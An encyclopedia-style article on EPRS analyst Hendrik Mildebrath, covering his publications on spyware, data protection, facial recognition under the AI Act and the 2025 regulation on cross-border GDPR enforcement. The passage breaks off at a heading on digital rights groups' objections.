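# Hendrik Mildebrath, policy analyst at the European Parliamentary Research Service

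## Mildebrath's role and published record

Hendrik Mildebrath is a policy analyst at the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the European Parliament's in-house research department. Mildebrath works in its Members' Research Service, which writes briefings and answers research requests for individual Members of the European Parliament. Mildebrath's published papers date back to September 2020 and deal mainly with data protection, state surveillance and spyware, with a few on elections, Brexit and the EU's constitutional arrangements. Little of this work concerns artificial intelligence. The main example is a 2021 paper on facial recognition, which Mildebrath wrote with a colleague, Tambiama Madiega. Madiega wrote the EPRS briefings on the EU's AI Act and AI liability without Mildebrath.

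This work often refers to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the use of personal data, which has applied since 2018. It also often refers to two courts. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets EU law. The European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) applies the European Convention on Human Rights and is part of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU but has a similar name to several EU bodies.

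There appears to be no public professional profile that gives Mildebrath's education or earlier career.

### What an analyst in the Members' Research Service does

The European Parliament set up the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) on 1 November 2013 by combining several of its analytical and support services. EPRS says it aims to offer a research capacity "of the kind to be found in many parliamentary democracies worldwide"; the best-known example is probably the Congressional Research Service in Washington. EPRS has four directorates: one for the library, one for impact assessment and foresight, one for resources, and the Members' Research Service, whose central task is to give all MEPs, whatever their party or committee, analysis of EU policy questions.

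For some of that work, an analyst answers a question from an MEP, and the answer normally stays with the MEP. EPRS also publishes papers on its own initiative, usually on subjects that MEPs will soon have to vote on or debate, and anyone can read these online. A list of published papers therefore understates how much work an analyst does.

Parliamentary committees also get advice from the Parliament's policy departments, which prepare notes on request and commission longer studies from outside experts. The Members' Research Service writes its papers in-house, with the analyst's name on the front page.

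The papers are formally for MEPs and their staff, but they reach a wider audience because the Parliament lets anyone reproduce them for non-commercial purposes if they acknowledge the source and send it a copy. For example, the Greek news site in.gr hosts the full text of Mildebrath's November 2024 briefing on spyware, which has a long passage on Greek surveillance law.

EPRS publishes in several formats, and the format is a fair guide to how much analysis to expect. An "At a Glance" note is about a page long and covers one development, for MEPs who have only a few minutes to read. Mildebrath (2021) used this format for *International transfers of personal data*, which starts from a CJEU judgment and sets out the test that follows from it.

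EPRS briefings have room for an argument, but their format varies. *Setting spyware standards after the Pegasus scandal* (Mildebrath, 2024) runs to twelve pages, with a front-page summary, an account of Parliament's recommendations, a legal discussion of what the EU has the power to regulate, a country-by-country assessment, and 34 endnotes. In April 2024, EPRS published two briefings by Mildebrath on the same proposed law, one an ordinary analysis and the other consisting largely of tables. Mildebrath explained the tables by describing the proposed rules as "detailed and innovative, yet also quite complex", particularly in their handling of the different phases of a procedure.

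In-depth analyses and studies are longer than briefings. An in-depth analysis can follow one legal question much further, or survey a large agreement chapter by chapter. Studies are the most substantial format. Mildebrath's 2022 study of the Pegasus affair, *Europe's PegasusGate*, includes an annex on how the CJEU understands national security. Two years later, Mildebrath cited that annex in an endnote to the spyware briefing instead of going over the case law again. Similarly, Mildebrath's one-page note *Greece's Predatorgate* (September 2022) summarised a fast-moving scandal and referred readers to the study for possible ways forward. Someone who reads only the note will therefore often see the conclusion without the reasoning behind it.

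### How an EU law is made, and where the papers come in

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws. The directly elected Parliament and the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the national governments, must then agree on the same text. In Parliament, a committee takes the file and appoints one MEP as rapporteur, who drafts amendments and looks for a majority. The full Parliament then votes on its position, and the Council settles its own. Negotiators for both work out a compromise with the Commission in meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council then formally adopt the result. EPRS has no vote at any of these stages, but its papers reach the people who do.

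Mildebrath followed one EU law from proposal to publication. The law concerns the procedure that national data protection regulators use in cross-border GDPR cases. Mildebrath wrote its entry, *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*, in the Legislative Train, the European Parliament's online tracker of EU legislation.

The Commission made its proposal on 4 July 2023, and within two weeks the Parliament's civil liberties committee had the German Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky as rapporteur. Parliament voted on its position on 10 April 2024. European Sources Online, a catalogue of EU documents at Cardiff University, dates both of Mildebrath's April briefings to 8 April, two days before that vote. The committee had finished drafting by then, so the briefings came too late to help anyone amend the text in committee. They could still be useful to MEPs outside the committee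 who had to vote on it, and for the negotiations with the Council, which had not yet begun.

Those negotiations were still under way when European elections were held in June 2024. In September the new Parliament appointed another rapporteur, Markéta Gregorová, a Czech MEP from the same political group, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on 16 June 2025. EPRS published another paper, *New GDPR procedural rules for cross-border cases* (2025), on 13 October, eight days before the full Parliament voted. The Council of the European Union (2025) recorded that the committee chair had put forward one compromise amendment, containing the deal, and that nobody had tabled any other. A paper published at that stage could explain the deal to MEPs but could hardly change it.

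The Council's approval on 17 November 2025 completed the procedure, according to *EU adopts new procedural rules to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement*, a report by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The EU published the law in its Official Journal on 12 December as Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, nearly two and a half years after the proposal.

Mildebrath's tracker entry runs up to that last date. It still contains the sentence "Trilogues are ongoing" a few paragraphs above the news that they had succeeded. Analysts add to these entries as a file progresses, so it helps to check when a given sentence was written.

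### The signed record

European Sources Online, the Cardiff catalogue, is the best starting point for a list of Mildebrath's papers, but it is incomplete. It lists ten titles from January 2021 to May 2024, and another version of the list counts eleven. Neither total is large enough to also include the facial recognition paper, the Pegasus study and the November 2024 briefing. Three more papers with Mildebrath's name on the front page are missing from the ten. Two are the European Parliament's *The CJEU judgment in the Schrems II case*, on the 2020 ruling that struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, and *Reaching the EU-US Data Privacy Framework*, on the American side of its replacement. The third is the note on Greece. These papers and the tracker entry bring the record to at least seventeen items.

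| Year | Title | Type | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | The CJEU judgment in the Schrems II case | At a Glance | none |
| 2021 | EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement: An analytical overview | In-depth analysis | Carmen-Cristina Cîrlig, Alessandro D'Alfonso, Issam Hallak, Frederik Scholaert, Jaan Soone, Carla Stamegna, Jana Titievskaia, Alex Benjamin Wilson |
| 2021 | Complementary executive capacity | Briefing | Rafał Mańko |
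| 2021 | EU-UK private-sector data flows after Brexit: Settling on adequacy | In-depth analysis | none |
| 2021 | International transfers of personal data | At a Glance | none |
| 2021 | Regulating facial recognition in the EU | In-depth analysis | Tambiama Madiega |
| 2022 | Europe's PegasusGate: Countering spyware abuse | Study | none |
| 2022 | Greece's Predatorgate: The latest chapter in Europe's spyware scandal? | At a Glance | none |
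| 2022 | Reaching the EU-US Data Privacy Framework: First reactions to Executive Order 14086 | Briefing | none |
| 2022 | EncroChat's path to Europe's highest courts | At a Glance | none |
| 2022 | Unpacking 'commercial surveillance': The state of tracking | Briefing | none |
| 2024 | An analysis of the newly proposed rules to strengthen GDPR enforcement… | Briefing | none |
| 2024 | A visual presentation of the newly proposed rules to strengthen GDPR enforcement… | Briefing | none |
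| 2024 | 'Europeanising' the electoral ballot | Briefing | Kamil Baranik, Micaela Del Monte, Silvia Kotanidis |
| 2024 | The arrival of e-voting and campaign technologies in Europe: Promise, perils and preparedness | Briefing | none |
| 2024 | Setting spyware standards after the Pegasus scandal | Briefing | none |
| 2025 | Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation | Legislative Train entry | none |

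Three of the joint papers lie outside the main subjects. The overview of the EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which governs relations between the two sides after Brexit, came out in January 2021, weeks after the agreement was signed and before the Parliament had given its consent. The agreement covers everything from fisheries to police cooperation, and the overview has nine authors, so no particular chapter can be credited to Mildebrath from the byline alone. *Complementary executive capacity*, from the following month, is a short constitutional paper with Rafał Mańko. *'Europeanising' the electoral ballot* has four authors and appeared in May 2024, a few weeks before the European elections. Mildebrath's next paper after the first two was on Brexit and data protection, and most of the later ones dealt with personal data and surveillance.

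Subject matter alone is weak evidence for adding a paper to Mildebrath's list, since analysts in the same service share a field. For example, Polona Car wrote the European Parliament's tracker entry, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, though its topic might well have suggested Mildebrath. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would rewrite parts of the GDPR, including its definition of personal data.

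### Telling the analyst's judgement from reported views

Under the standard disclaimer in EPRS papers, each document is background material for MEPs and their staff, its content is the "sole responsibility of its author(s)", and any opinions in it "should not be taken to represent an official position of the Parliament". A newspaper would therefore be wrong to attribute a sentence of Mildebrath's to the European Parliament. The disclaimer also implies that the papers may contain opinions, even though EPRS promises "independent, objective and authoritative information".

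Most of the views in a briefing are other people's, and Mildebrath usually says whose they are. For example, the spyware briefing discusses Greek law, which lets two prosecutors approve surveillance on national security grounds without a judge. Mildebrath reports that Kostas Chrysogonos, a professor of constitutional law and former MEP, questioned whether this was constitutional, and that the Greek authority for communications privacy agreed, without endorsing their view. Similarly, the many sentences that report what Parliament found, proposed or considered do not commit Mildebrath to those positions. When an EPRS paper sets out policy options for MEPs, including an option does not mean the author supports it.

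When the law is unsettled, however, an analyst has to go beyond reporting and say how it probably stands. At these points Mildebrath tends to write "arguably". In the spyware briefing, the word introduces the view that the CJEU could exercise at least a "limited abuse control" over governments that keep using national security laws for other purposes. Mildebrath attributes that view to no one else. The tracker entry on GDPR procedure lists what the Commission's proposal would do, and only the last item, on the scope of certain urgent decisions, is qualified. It begins "(arguably) restricting", which marks it as an interpretation of the text that could be disputed.

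Later in the spyware briefing, Mildebrath writes that Pegasus, the phone-hacking software at the centre of the scandal, was "arguably" illegal by design under Polish law. Here, though, "arguably" is closer to "some people argue", because the endnote attributes this argument to a Polish Senate committee and two Polish expert opinions.

Some of the firmest judgements carry no flag. Mildebrath states that the spyware standards Parliament proposed go further than the minimum that the ECtHR and the CJEU have so far required, a legal assessment that a government lawyer might contest. According to the briefing, Greece's practice of notifying people of surveillance only when they ask defeats the purpose, because people under secret surveillance rarely know to ask. The briefing cites no professor or other authority for that criticism. A better test than the adverb, then, is whether the sentence or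 its endnote attributes the view to anyone else. If neither does, it is reasonable to read the view as the author's.

Mildebrath is the only author named on the front of the spyware briefing, but thanks two colleagues in the Members' Research Service, Piotr Bąkowski and Mar Negreiro, in an endnote for help in drafting the sections on Poland and Spain. According to another endnote, the country assessments rest on desk research, concentrate on the legal framework and are not meant to be exhaustive, and practice may differ from what the statutes provide.

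## Facial recognition, the draft AI Act and election technology

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulating facial recognition in the EU* (Madiega and Mildebrath, 2021) examined how the proposal would affect facial recognition and whether existing law was adequate. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with important changes, so the paper does not accurately describe all of the current rules.

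### What the software does

Facial recognition software measures a face in a picture and turns the measurements into a template that it can compare with others. Verification compares one face with one stored template to check that people are who they say they are. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, explains in *Biometric recognition systems* that phones do this when their owners unlock them, and that the data stays on the phone. Identification compares one face with many templates to find out whose it is. Categorisation groups people by traits such as age or sex, without needing to identify them.

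The police could connect a camera in a railway station to a watchlist and have software check everyone who walks past. They could instead leave the software off and search the recordings after a robbery. The station's operator could use the same camera to estimate how old passers-by are, say to decide which adverts to show. The legal position is very different in each case.

### Error, discrimination and surveillance

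Madiega and Mildebrath accepted that facial recognition has benefits for public safety and security, but weighed these against its intrusiveness, its spread and its tendency to make mistakes.

Zulehner's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a Vienna law student's thesis that draws on their paper, lists the usual causes of error: poor lighting, low resolution, an unusual expression, or a reference photo taken many years earlier. The software may miss someone it should have recognised, or match a face to the wrong person. In a large crowd, even a low rate of wrong matches can make most alerts false. If 100,000 people walk past the station camera in a day, ten of them are on the watchlist, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will flag about 100 people whom the police are not looking for. Even if it also catches all ten people on the watchlist, about ten out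 of every eleven alerts will be false.

Errors can also be more common for some groups than for others. Zulehner cites a 2018 test by two US scientists in which error rates were highest for dark-skinned women and lowest for light-skinned men, and blames training data made up mostly of white, middle-aged men. The test was about guessing a person's sex, which is categorisation, so it doesn't show how often a police watchlist would pick out the wrong woman, but it is a reason to check. Someone the software wrongly identifies as a suspect may find it harder to prove their innocence. If this happens more often to one ethnic group, it raises a problem under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which forbids discrimination.

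Better software would reduce these errors, but it would also make surveillance more effective. People in a crowd normally have some anonymity, and they may stay away from a demonstration if they expect the police to identify them. Drawing on the paper, Zulehner reports the Italian data protection authority's view that a live system for monitoring migrants as they disembarked could be "a form of indiscriminate mass surveillance".

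### The law that already applied

EU law already regulated the use of facial images in 2021. The GDPR generally forbids organisations from processing biometric data to identify someone, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Police work comes under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Graydon (2022) sets out its conditions in *Can the use of facial recognition technologies (FRTs) in law enforcement be…*. The police may process biometric data to identify someone only where this is "strictly necessary" and with appropriate safeguards. They also need one of a few listed grounds, the most important being that EU or national law authorises the processing.

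The words "strictly necessary" give courts considerable room for interpretation, but Madiega and Mildebrath thought that legal uncertainties and complexities would remain even if courts read the existing law broadly to close its gaps. Two cases that Graydon describes help show why. Hamburg's police built a database of face templates from video and images collected around the G20 summit in 2017. The city's data protection authority ordered them to delete the templates, but an administrative court reversed the order. The authority then sought to appeal, arguing that no law allowed the database and that it was not strictly necessary anyway. In the UK, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in 2020 because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.

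Both rulings came after the police had used the technology, and each depended on one force's practice under one country's rules. A police force elsewhere could not tell from them whether its own station camera was lawful. The age-estimating camera arguably escapes the GDPR's special protection for biometric data, even if a court reads the rest of the law generously, because that protection covers data used to identify someone and the camera identifies nobody.

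### What the 2021 draft would have done

The Commission responded by proposing additional rules that depended on the risk of each use. The draft banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, but each country could pass a law allowing it to search for victims of crime, including missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find people suspected of serious offences. These offences had to be among the 32 listed for European arrest warrants, which include fraud, and carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. A judge or an independent authority had to approve each use, in advance except in an emergency.

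The draft did not ban the police from searching the station's recordings afterwards. It classed such searches as high-risk, so the software had to pass a conformity assessment, a pre-sale check that it met the law's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. According to European Law Blog's *Pre-market requirements, prior authorisation and lex specialis* (2021), these requirements were the same as for live systems. Madiega and Mildebrath noted that the draft also allowed many uses outside law enforcement on the same condition, including at borders, on public transport and in schools.

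Age estimation came under the lightest rules, those for categorisation systems, which the paper describes as "low risk" and subject only to limited duties to be transparent and inform people. The station's operator would have had to do little more than tell passers-by about the system.

### Objections, and the case for allowing some uses

Madiega and Mildebrath reported that critics disputed the line between high and low risk and wanted less leeway for national governments, and that some wanted a complete ban. Critics also feared "standardisation and self-regulation" without proper public oversight. The draft did let makers of biometric identification software assess their own products if they had fully followed official technical standards. Otherwise, an outside body had to assess the software.

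European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, attacked the distinction between live and later matching. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* argues that there is "no salient difference" between them in human rights terms, since people who fear being tracked will stay away from a protest either way. This seems right about the fear, and recordings may even be worse in one respect, because the police can search months of them for someone who was of no interest at the time. AlgorithmWatch also asks how long the delay must be for matching to count as later, since the police could easily avoid the ban if a minute were enough.

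Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace analysis suggests EU AI Act could curtail biometrics regulation* covers an analysis by the legal scholar Lilian Edwards for the Ada Lovelace Institute. Edwards objected that the ban might sometimes be weaker than existing data protection law. If the AI Act also stopped countries from setting stricter rules, it could leave people with less protection than before.

The case for permitting live facial matching is strongest when a child is missing or an attack is imminent, because hours matter and there may be no other method as fast. A court can limit a search to one person, at one station, for one afternoon, but the software still has to scan everyone who passes, and the cameras have to be ready beforehand. People who are more worried about the scanning and the cameras tend to want a ban, while those who accept that a court can limit the search tend to want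 safeguards.

Matching faces after the event is easier to defend, at least in ordinary criminal cases. European Law Blog describes a burglary case in Lyon in which police identified the defendant with facial recognition. The defendant challenged its reliability in 2019 and lost, after the prosecutor explained that it was only one of several tools in the investigation. Investigators working from recordings have time to look for other evidence before arresting anyone, whereas an officer who gets a live alert may have only seconds to decide what to do.

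A study for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states*, sorts opinion into active promotion, support with safeguards, a moratorium and an outright ban. The Commission's draft AI Act clearly fell into the second category. The EU's own data protection bodies had already called for a general ban in public places by the time the paper came out, as Biometric Update's *Facial recognition in Europe* recounts.

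### What the EU adopted

The European Parliament moved towards the critics' position. On 6 October 2021, three weeks after the paper appeared, it passed a resolution calling for police facial recognition to stop until, among other conditions, its results were unbiased and there was evidence it was necessary. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament votes in favor of banning the use of facial recognition* reports that Parliament also wanted to stop police from using private face databases. In June 2023, MEPs voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a negotiating position on the AI Act that included a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*.

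They did not get it. The final law keeps the structure of the Commission's draft for live police matching but changes the details. It changes the rules on categorisation much more.

| Use of the station camera | April 2021 draft | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live police matching | Ban, with exceptions that each country could adopt | Ban, with narrower exceptions and more safeguards | Ban in force since February 2025 |
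| Police search of recordings | High-risk: conformity assessment | High-risk, plus outside approval for many searches for suspects | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| Sorting passers-by by age | Low risk: duty to inform people | Duty to inform people; high-risk status unclear | Duty to inform in force; any high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |

The list of offences that can justify live matching fell from 32 to 16, and the offence must now carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to *Article 5*, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision. The police must now assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and notify two regulators. But the exception for missing children now covers missing people of any age. Zulehner concludes that the ban is less strict than it looks, because its scope is limited and its exceptions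 are broad. The limited scope probably matters more, because a private company that identifies people live at a stadium entrance is outside the ban, though still subject to the GDPR and the high-risk rules.

Under the adopted law, police who search recordings for a particular suspect must ask a judge or an administrative authority for approval within 48 hours. They don't need approval to first identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence, which would cover many searches after a station robbery. The law also forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, which partly meets EDRi's point. It deals less well with AlgorithmWatch's question. Its definition of live use includes "limited short delays", so police should not be able to avoid the rules on live use by waiting a minute, but it sets no minimum delay after which use stops counting as live.

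The 2021 paper is now most out of date on categorisation. Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer someone's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or other beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, except for some labelling and filtering of images, including by the police. Age is not on the list, so the station's operator can still estimate it. It is less clear whether this is high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes categorisation by "sensitive or protected" characteristics, and the Charter forbids age discrimination. But the Act's preamble ties that entry to the GDPR's special categories of data, which don't include age. The reading that age estimation isn't high-risk under this entry seems more natural, though an operator might reasonably want a regulator to confirm it.

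The adopted law also bans building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage. It also lets countries pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification, which largely resolves Edwards's worry about the ban on live matching.

### The 2026 change of dates

The bans began to apply on 2 February 2025, and two days later the Commission approved draft guidelines on them, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The high-risk rules were due to follow in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. This law is separate from the Digital Omnibus proposal that would amend the GDPR. The high-risk rules for biometric systems are now due to apply from 2 December 2027, according to SCL's *European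 Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The Omnibus also added two practices to the list of banned ones, neither of which concerns facial recognition. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, the AI Act has since 2 December 2026 banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

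For the station camera, the delay mainly affects recordings. Until December 2027, police who search them must comply with the Law Enforcement Directive and national law, but not with the AI Act's high-risk duties. In 2021, Madiega and Mildebrath thought that roughly this framework left too much uncertain.

### Who wrote the other AI papers

Madiega wrote a general briefing on the AI Act and a February 2023 briefing on AI liability. Stefano De Luca wrote the Parliament's tracking page on the AI Liability Directive. The Commission proposed that directive in September 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year.

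Mildebrath does not appear to have written a paper mainly about AI since 2024. The list at European Sources Online is too incomplete to confirm this, but the known work after May 2024 deals with spyware and GDPR procedure.

### Election technology

AI comes up in *The arrival of e-voting and campaign technologies in Europe* (Mildebrath, 2024), a briefing from May 2024, shortly before the European elections. Mildebrath distinguishes voting technology from campaign technology. Authorities in Belgium, Bulgaria, Estonia, France and one district of Portugal had already used electronic voting. Data-driven campaigning, in which parties use voter data to decide whom to address and what to tell them, was much more widespread. Mildebrath traces its appeal to Barack Obama's presidential campaigns and describes European parties and election authorities as traditionally slow to adopt such tools.

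The legal analysis concentrates on the tools that parties use to create and distribute content. Mildebrath distinguishes between parties, the online services that carry their messages, and the companies that supply content-creation software, because each has different duties. The GDPR and the e-Privacy Directive restrict what they may do with personal data, and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, adds duties on transparency and risk management. The risks behind these rules are that a party may use personal data that voters never meant to give it, voters may not know who paid for a message or why they are seeing it, and a large platform may spread material that distorts an election.

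Mildebrath reports that experts expected parties to use AI more in their communication. The briefing also says that the duties would become stricter after the June 2024 elections, once the AI Act and a new regulation on political advertising applied. The advertising regulation has applied in full since October 2025.

The AI Act has taken longer. It classes AI systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, so the Omnibus also postponed the rules for them to December 2027. Tools that only help to organise a campaign are not in this class. According to SCL, a separate duty to watermark AI-generated content so that others can detect it was delayed to 2 December 2026. This duty applies to the companies that supply AI tools, including the tools that parties use to write their messages.

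## Data protection across borders

Besides the tracker entry and the two April 2024 briefings on cross-border GDPR enforcement, Mildebrath also wrote a general briefing in January 2024, which is missing from the Cardiff catalogue. Mildebrath was still updating it that December, when the third edition appeared (Mildebrath, 2024). The catalogue record for the October 2025 note on the finished law lists the European Parliamentary Research Service as the source and names no personal author, so there is no good reason to credit the note to Mildebrath.

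### How a cross-border complaint works

Suppose a woman in Vienna asks a company with headquarters in Dublin and customers across the EU for a copy of all the data it holds on her, and gets only part of it. She can complain to the Austrian supervisory authority, but it can't decide the case alone. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" mechanism, the authority in the country of the company's main establishment takes the lead, here the Irish Data Protection Commission. The Austrian authority becomes an "authority concerned", as do those of other countries where the company's conduct substantially affects people. This lets the company deal with a single regulator, while the woman can still ask the Austrian authority for updates.

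*Newly proposed rules to strengthen GDPR enforcement in cross-border cases* (Mildebrath, 2024) describes the steps that follow. The Irish authority investigates, shares relevant information with the other authorities and sends them a draft decision. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". The objection must dispute whether the company broke the GDPR, or whether the planned action complies with it, and show that the draft poses a significant risk. If nobody objects, the draft becomes binding. If the Irish authority accepts an objection, it revises the draft and the others have two weeks to review the new version.

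If the Irish regulator rejects an objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit. The Board has a month, which it can extend, to decide by a two-thirds majority. If it fails, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority. The Irish regulator must follow the Board's decision.

### Where cases stalled

A majority of data protection authorities can overrule the Irish Data Protection Commission, but only after it has issued a draft decision. The GDPR requires the draft "without delay" but sets no specific deadline.

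Rights groups such as noyb, chaired by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) blamed Ireland and Luxembourg in particular, whose authorities between them oversaw the world's four largest technology companies by market value. The Irish authority replied that it was running by far the largest number of big cross-border investigations. By April 2023 it had concluded 75% of the cross-border complaints for which it was mainly responsible. In response, the groups pointed out that Meta's record fine of €1.2 billion came after ten years of proceedings and amounted to about three weeks of the company's 2022 profit. Michal Bobek, then an Advocate General who advised the CJEU, said the fear of weak enforcement was so far "hypothetical and unsubstantiated", but that the system would need a "major revision" if the fear proved right.

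Mildebrath also lists less dramatic causes. Some authorities lacked money or staff. A company could move its main establishment during a case, which sent the case to a different authority. Authorities often discovered that they disagreed only after a draft had been presented.

If the Irish regulator did nothing, the Austrian regulator could take urgent measures, but only within Austria and for at most three months. Bobek warned that the tools for dealing with an inactive lead authority might turn out to be "paper tigers".

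### Mildebrath's case against the 2023 proposal

The Commission's main idea was to have authorities raise their disagreements earlier. The lead authority would send the others an early "summary of key issues", and they would comment before the main investigation. In complaint-based cases, the Board would settle any lasting dispute about the scope of the investigation. In return, the other authorities' later objections could rest only on facts in the draft decision and could not widen the allegations.

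Mildebrath (2024), in *An analysis of the newly proposed rules to strengthen GDPR enforcement*, concluded that giving the authorities concerned more say at the start of a case and less at the end might slow enforcement and deepen the discord between authorities. The authorities concerned would gain less at the start than they would lose at the end. Suppose the Dublin authority begins by asking only whether a company answered a Viennese woman's request in full, and then finds that the company had also been selling her data. The Vienna authority could not have raised the sale at the start, because nobody knew about it. If Dublin left the sale out of its draft decision, Vienna could not raise it then either, because that would widen the allegations.

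The opposing argument is reasonable, since an objection that arrives after a two-year investigation can waste much of the work, and one authority decides faster than twenty-seven. Mildebrath presents this argument but doubts that late objections were the main cause of delay, and sees no sign that authorities were abusing them. The briefing suggests gentler remedies, including firm deadlines, a shared case-tracking system, and a rule that anyone who objects late must explain why. The German Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, had similarly complained that the proposal set no persuasive deadlines for lead authorities, though many people saw those authorities as the bottleneck.

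Several of Mildebrath's points are legal judgements on which lawyers could differ. For example, he thinks the Austrian data protection authority could arguably be allowed to formally ask the Irish one to open a case, with the European Data Protection Board deciding if the Irish authority refused, without violating the independence the GDPR guarantees to each authority. His reason is that the CJEU has held that this independence exists to protect individuals, not to give regulators a special status.

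Mildebrath also considered whether the European Data Protection Board may order a lead authority to investigate further. The Irish data protection authority and Meta said it could not. Mildebrath leaned towards the Board's view that it could, partly because a lead authority could otherwise escape scrutiny by investigating very little. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, dismissed the Irish authority's challenges on this point in January 2025.

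In the briefing, Mildebrath wrote that the proposal might exclude purely legal objections, but acknowledged in an endnote that a milder reading was possible. Mildebrath was more confident about urgent measures, concluding that the Austrian authority probably could not use them just because the Irish authority was slow or had set too low a fine.

### What Parliament and the Council changed

The European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*, Mildebrath's tracker entry, covers the proposal's later progress. Parliament wanted more power for complainants, the authorities concerned and the Board. It adopted the idea of a formal request to open a case. It would also have let authorities take any disagreement over the early summary to the Board for a "procedural determination", which noyb had proposed under the same name. In the European Parliamentary Research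 Service's *Newly proposed GDPR procedural rules* (2024), the December edition of the general briefing, Mildebrath describes the Council as moving largely in Parliament's direction while staying closer to the Commission's text.

| Issue | Commission, July 2023 | Parliament, April 2024 | Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a draft decision | None | Deadlines, with court action against a lead authority that missed them | 15 months, or 12 in simple cases, with limited extensions |
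| Early disagreements | Board decides on scope, in complaint cases only | Board can decide on anything in the early summary | Board decides on scope, in complaint cases only |
| Later objections | Only on facts in the draft decision; no wider allegations | Some limits remain | On facts and law in the draft or the authorities' shared file; limits on reopening the scope |
| Inactive lead authority | Little new | Others can formally ask it to open a case | Others can act temporarily at home if an extended deadline passes |
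| Access to documents | Company sees the file; complainant depends on the authority's consent | Parties see a joint file | Both can ask to see the file, the complainant only if the decision may go against them |

The result on objections is much closer to Mildebrath's view than to the Commission's draft. An authority that stayed silent or agreed at the start cannot reopen the scope of the investigation unless the lead authority failed to investigate what they had agreed, or new elements show a significant risk to people's rights. Mildebrath had suggested a similar rule as a fallback. In the example, Vienna could probably now object that the draft decision ignored the sale of data. If Dublin opened an investigation on its own initiative, an authority that commented on the scope but never reached agreement also appears to keep its right to object.

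The formal request to open a case did not survive.

### The Vienna complaint under the new rules

The final text is the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025). It gives the woman in Vienna a timetable instead of a mostly open-ended wait.

| Step | GDPR alone | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna sends the complaint to Dublin | None | 6 weeks |
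| Dublin confirms that it is in charge | None | 6 weeks from receiving the complaint |
| Dublin sends its summary of key issues | No such step | 3 months after confirming |
| Other authorities comment, then Dublin replies | No such step | 4 weeks each, plus 2 if necessary |
| Company and complainant respond to preliminary findings | Left to national law | 3 to 6 weeks |
| Dublin submits a draft decision | "Without delay" | 15 months after confirming, plus up to 12 in exceptional cases |
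| Other authorities object | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Dublin adopts the decision if nobody objects | None | 1 month |
| Dublin revises the draft or goes to the Board if somebody does | None | 3 months |
| Board first checks whether the objections qualify | None | 4 weeks |

If everyone uses all the time available and nobody objects, she gets a decision after about 20 months, or about 32 if Dublin takes the full extension, whereas noyb had asked for six months.

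Her complaint may well end sooner. It concerns her right of access, so either authority can close it if the evidence shows that the company has handed over the missing data. She then has four weeks to object. The Dublin authority can also choose a "simple cooperation procedure" for a routine case, which skips the early summary and cuts the deadline for a draft to 12 months. Any other authority can block that choice within two weeks.

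The deadlines are less strict than they look, because a step that an authority takes late is still valid. The company can't escape a fine because the Irish authority missed a date. That seems sensible, but it also means that the authority faces few consequences for being late. A complainant can, however, sue an authority for failing to handle her case, and the court must then take missed deadlines into account.

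If the Irish data protection authority, as lead authority, extends the 15-month deadline and then misses the extended one, its Austrian counterpart can take temporary measures in Austria without proving urgency, provided it has warned the Irish authority of the need to act. On a literal reading, this applies only if the Irish authority asked for an extension. If it simply let the first deadline pass, the Austrian authority would still have to prove urgency in the usual way, which was the difficulty Mildebrath identified in 2024.

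McMahon notes in *New regulation to streamline cross border GDPR enforcement* that the regulation came into force on 1 January 2026, but according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) it applies only from 2 April 2027. A complaint made in December 2026 will go through the old procedure, although the new rules on disputes will cover it if it reaches the Board after 2 April 2027. The first 15-month deadlines for new complaints will probably fall in the autumn of 2028.

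### Objections from digital rights groups

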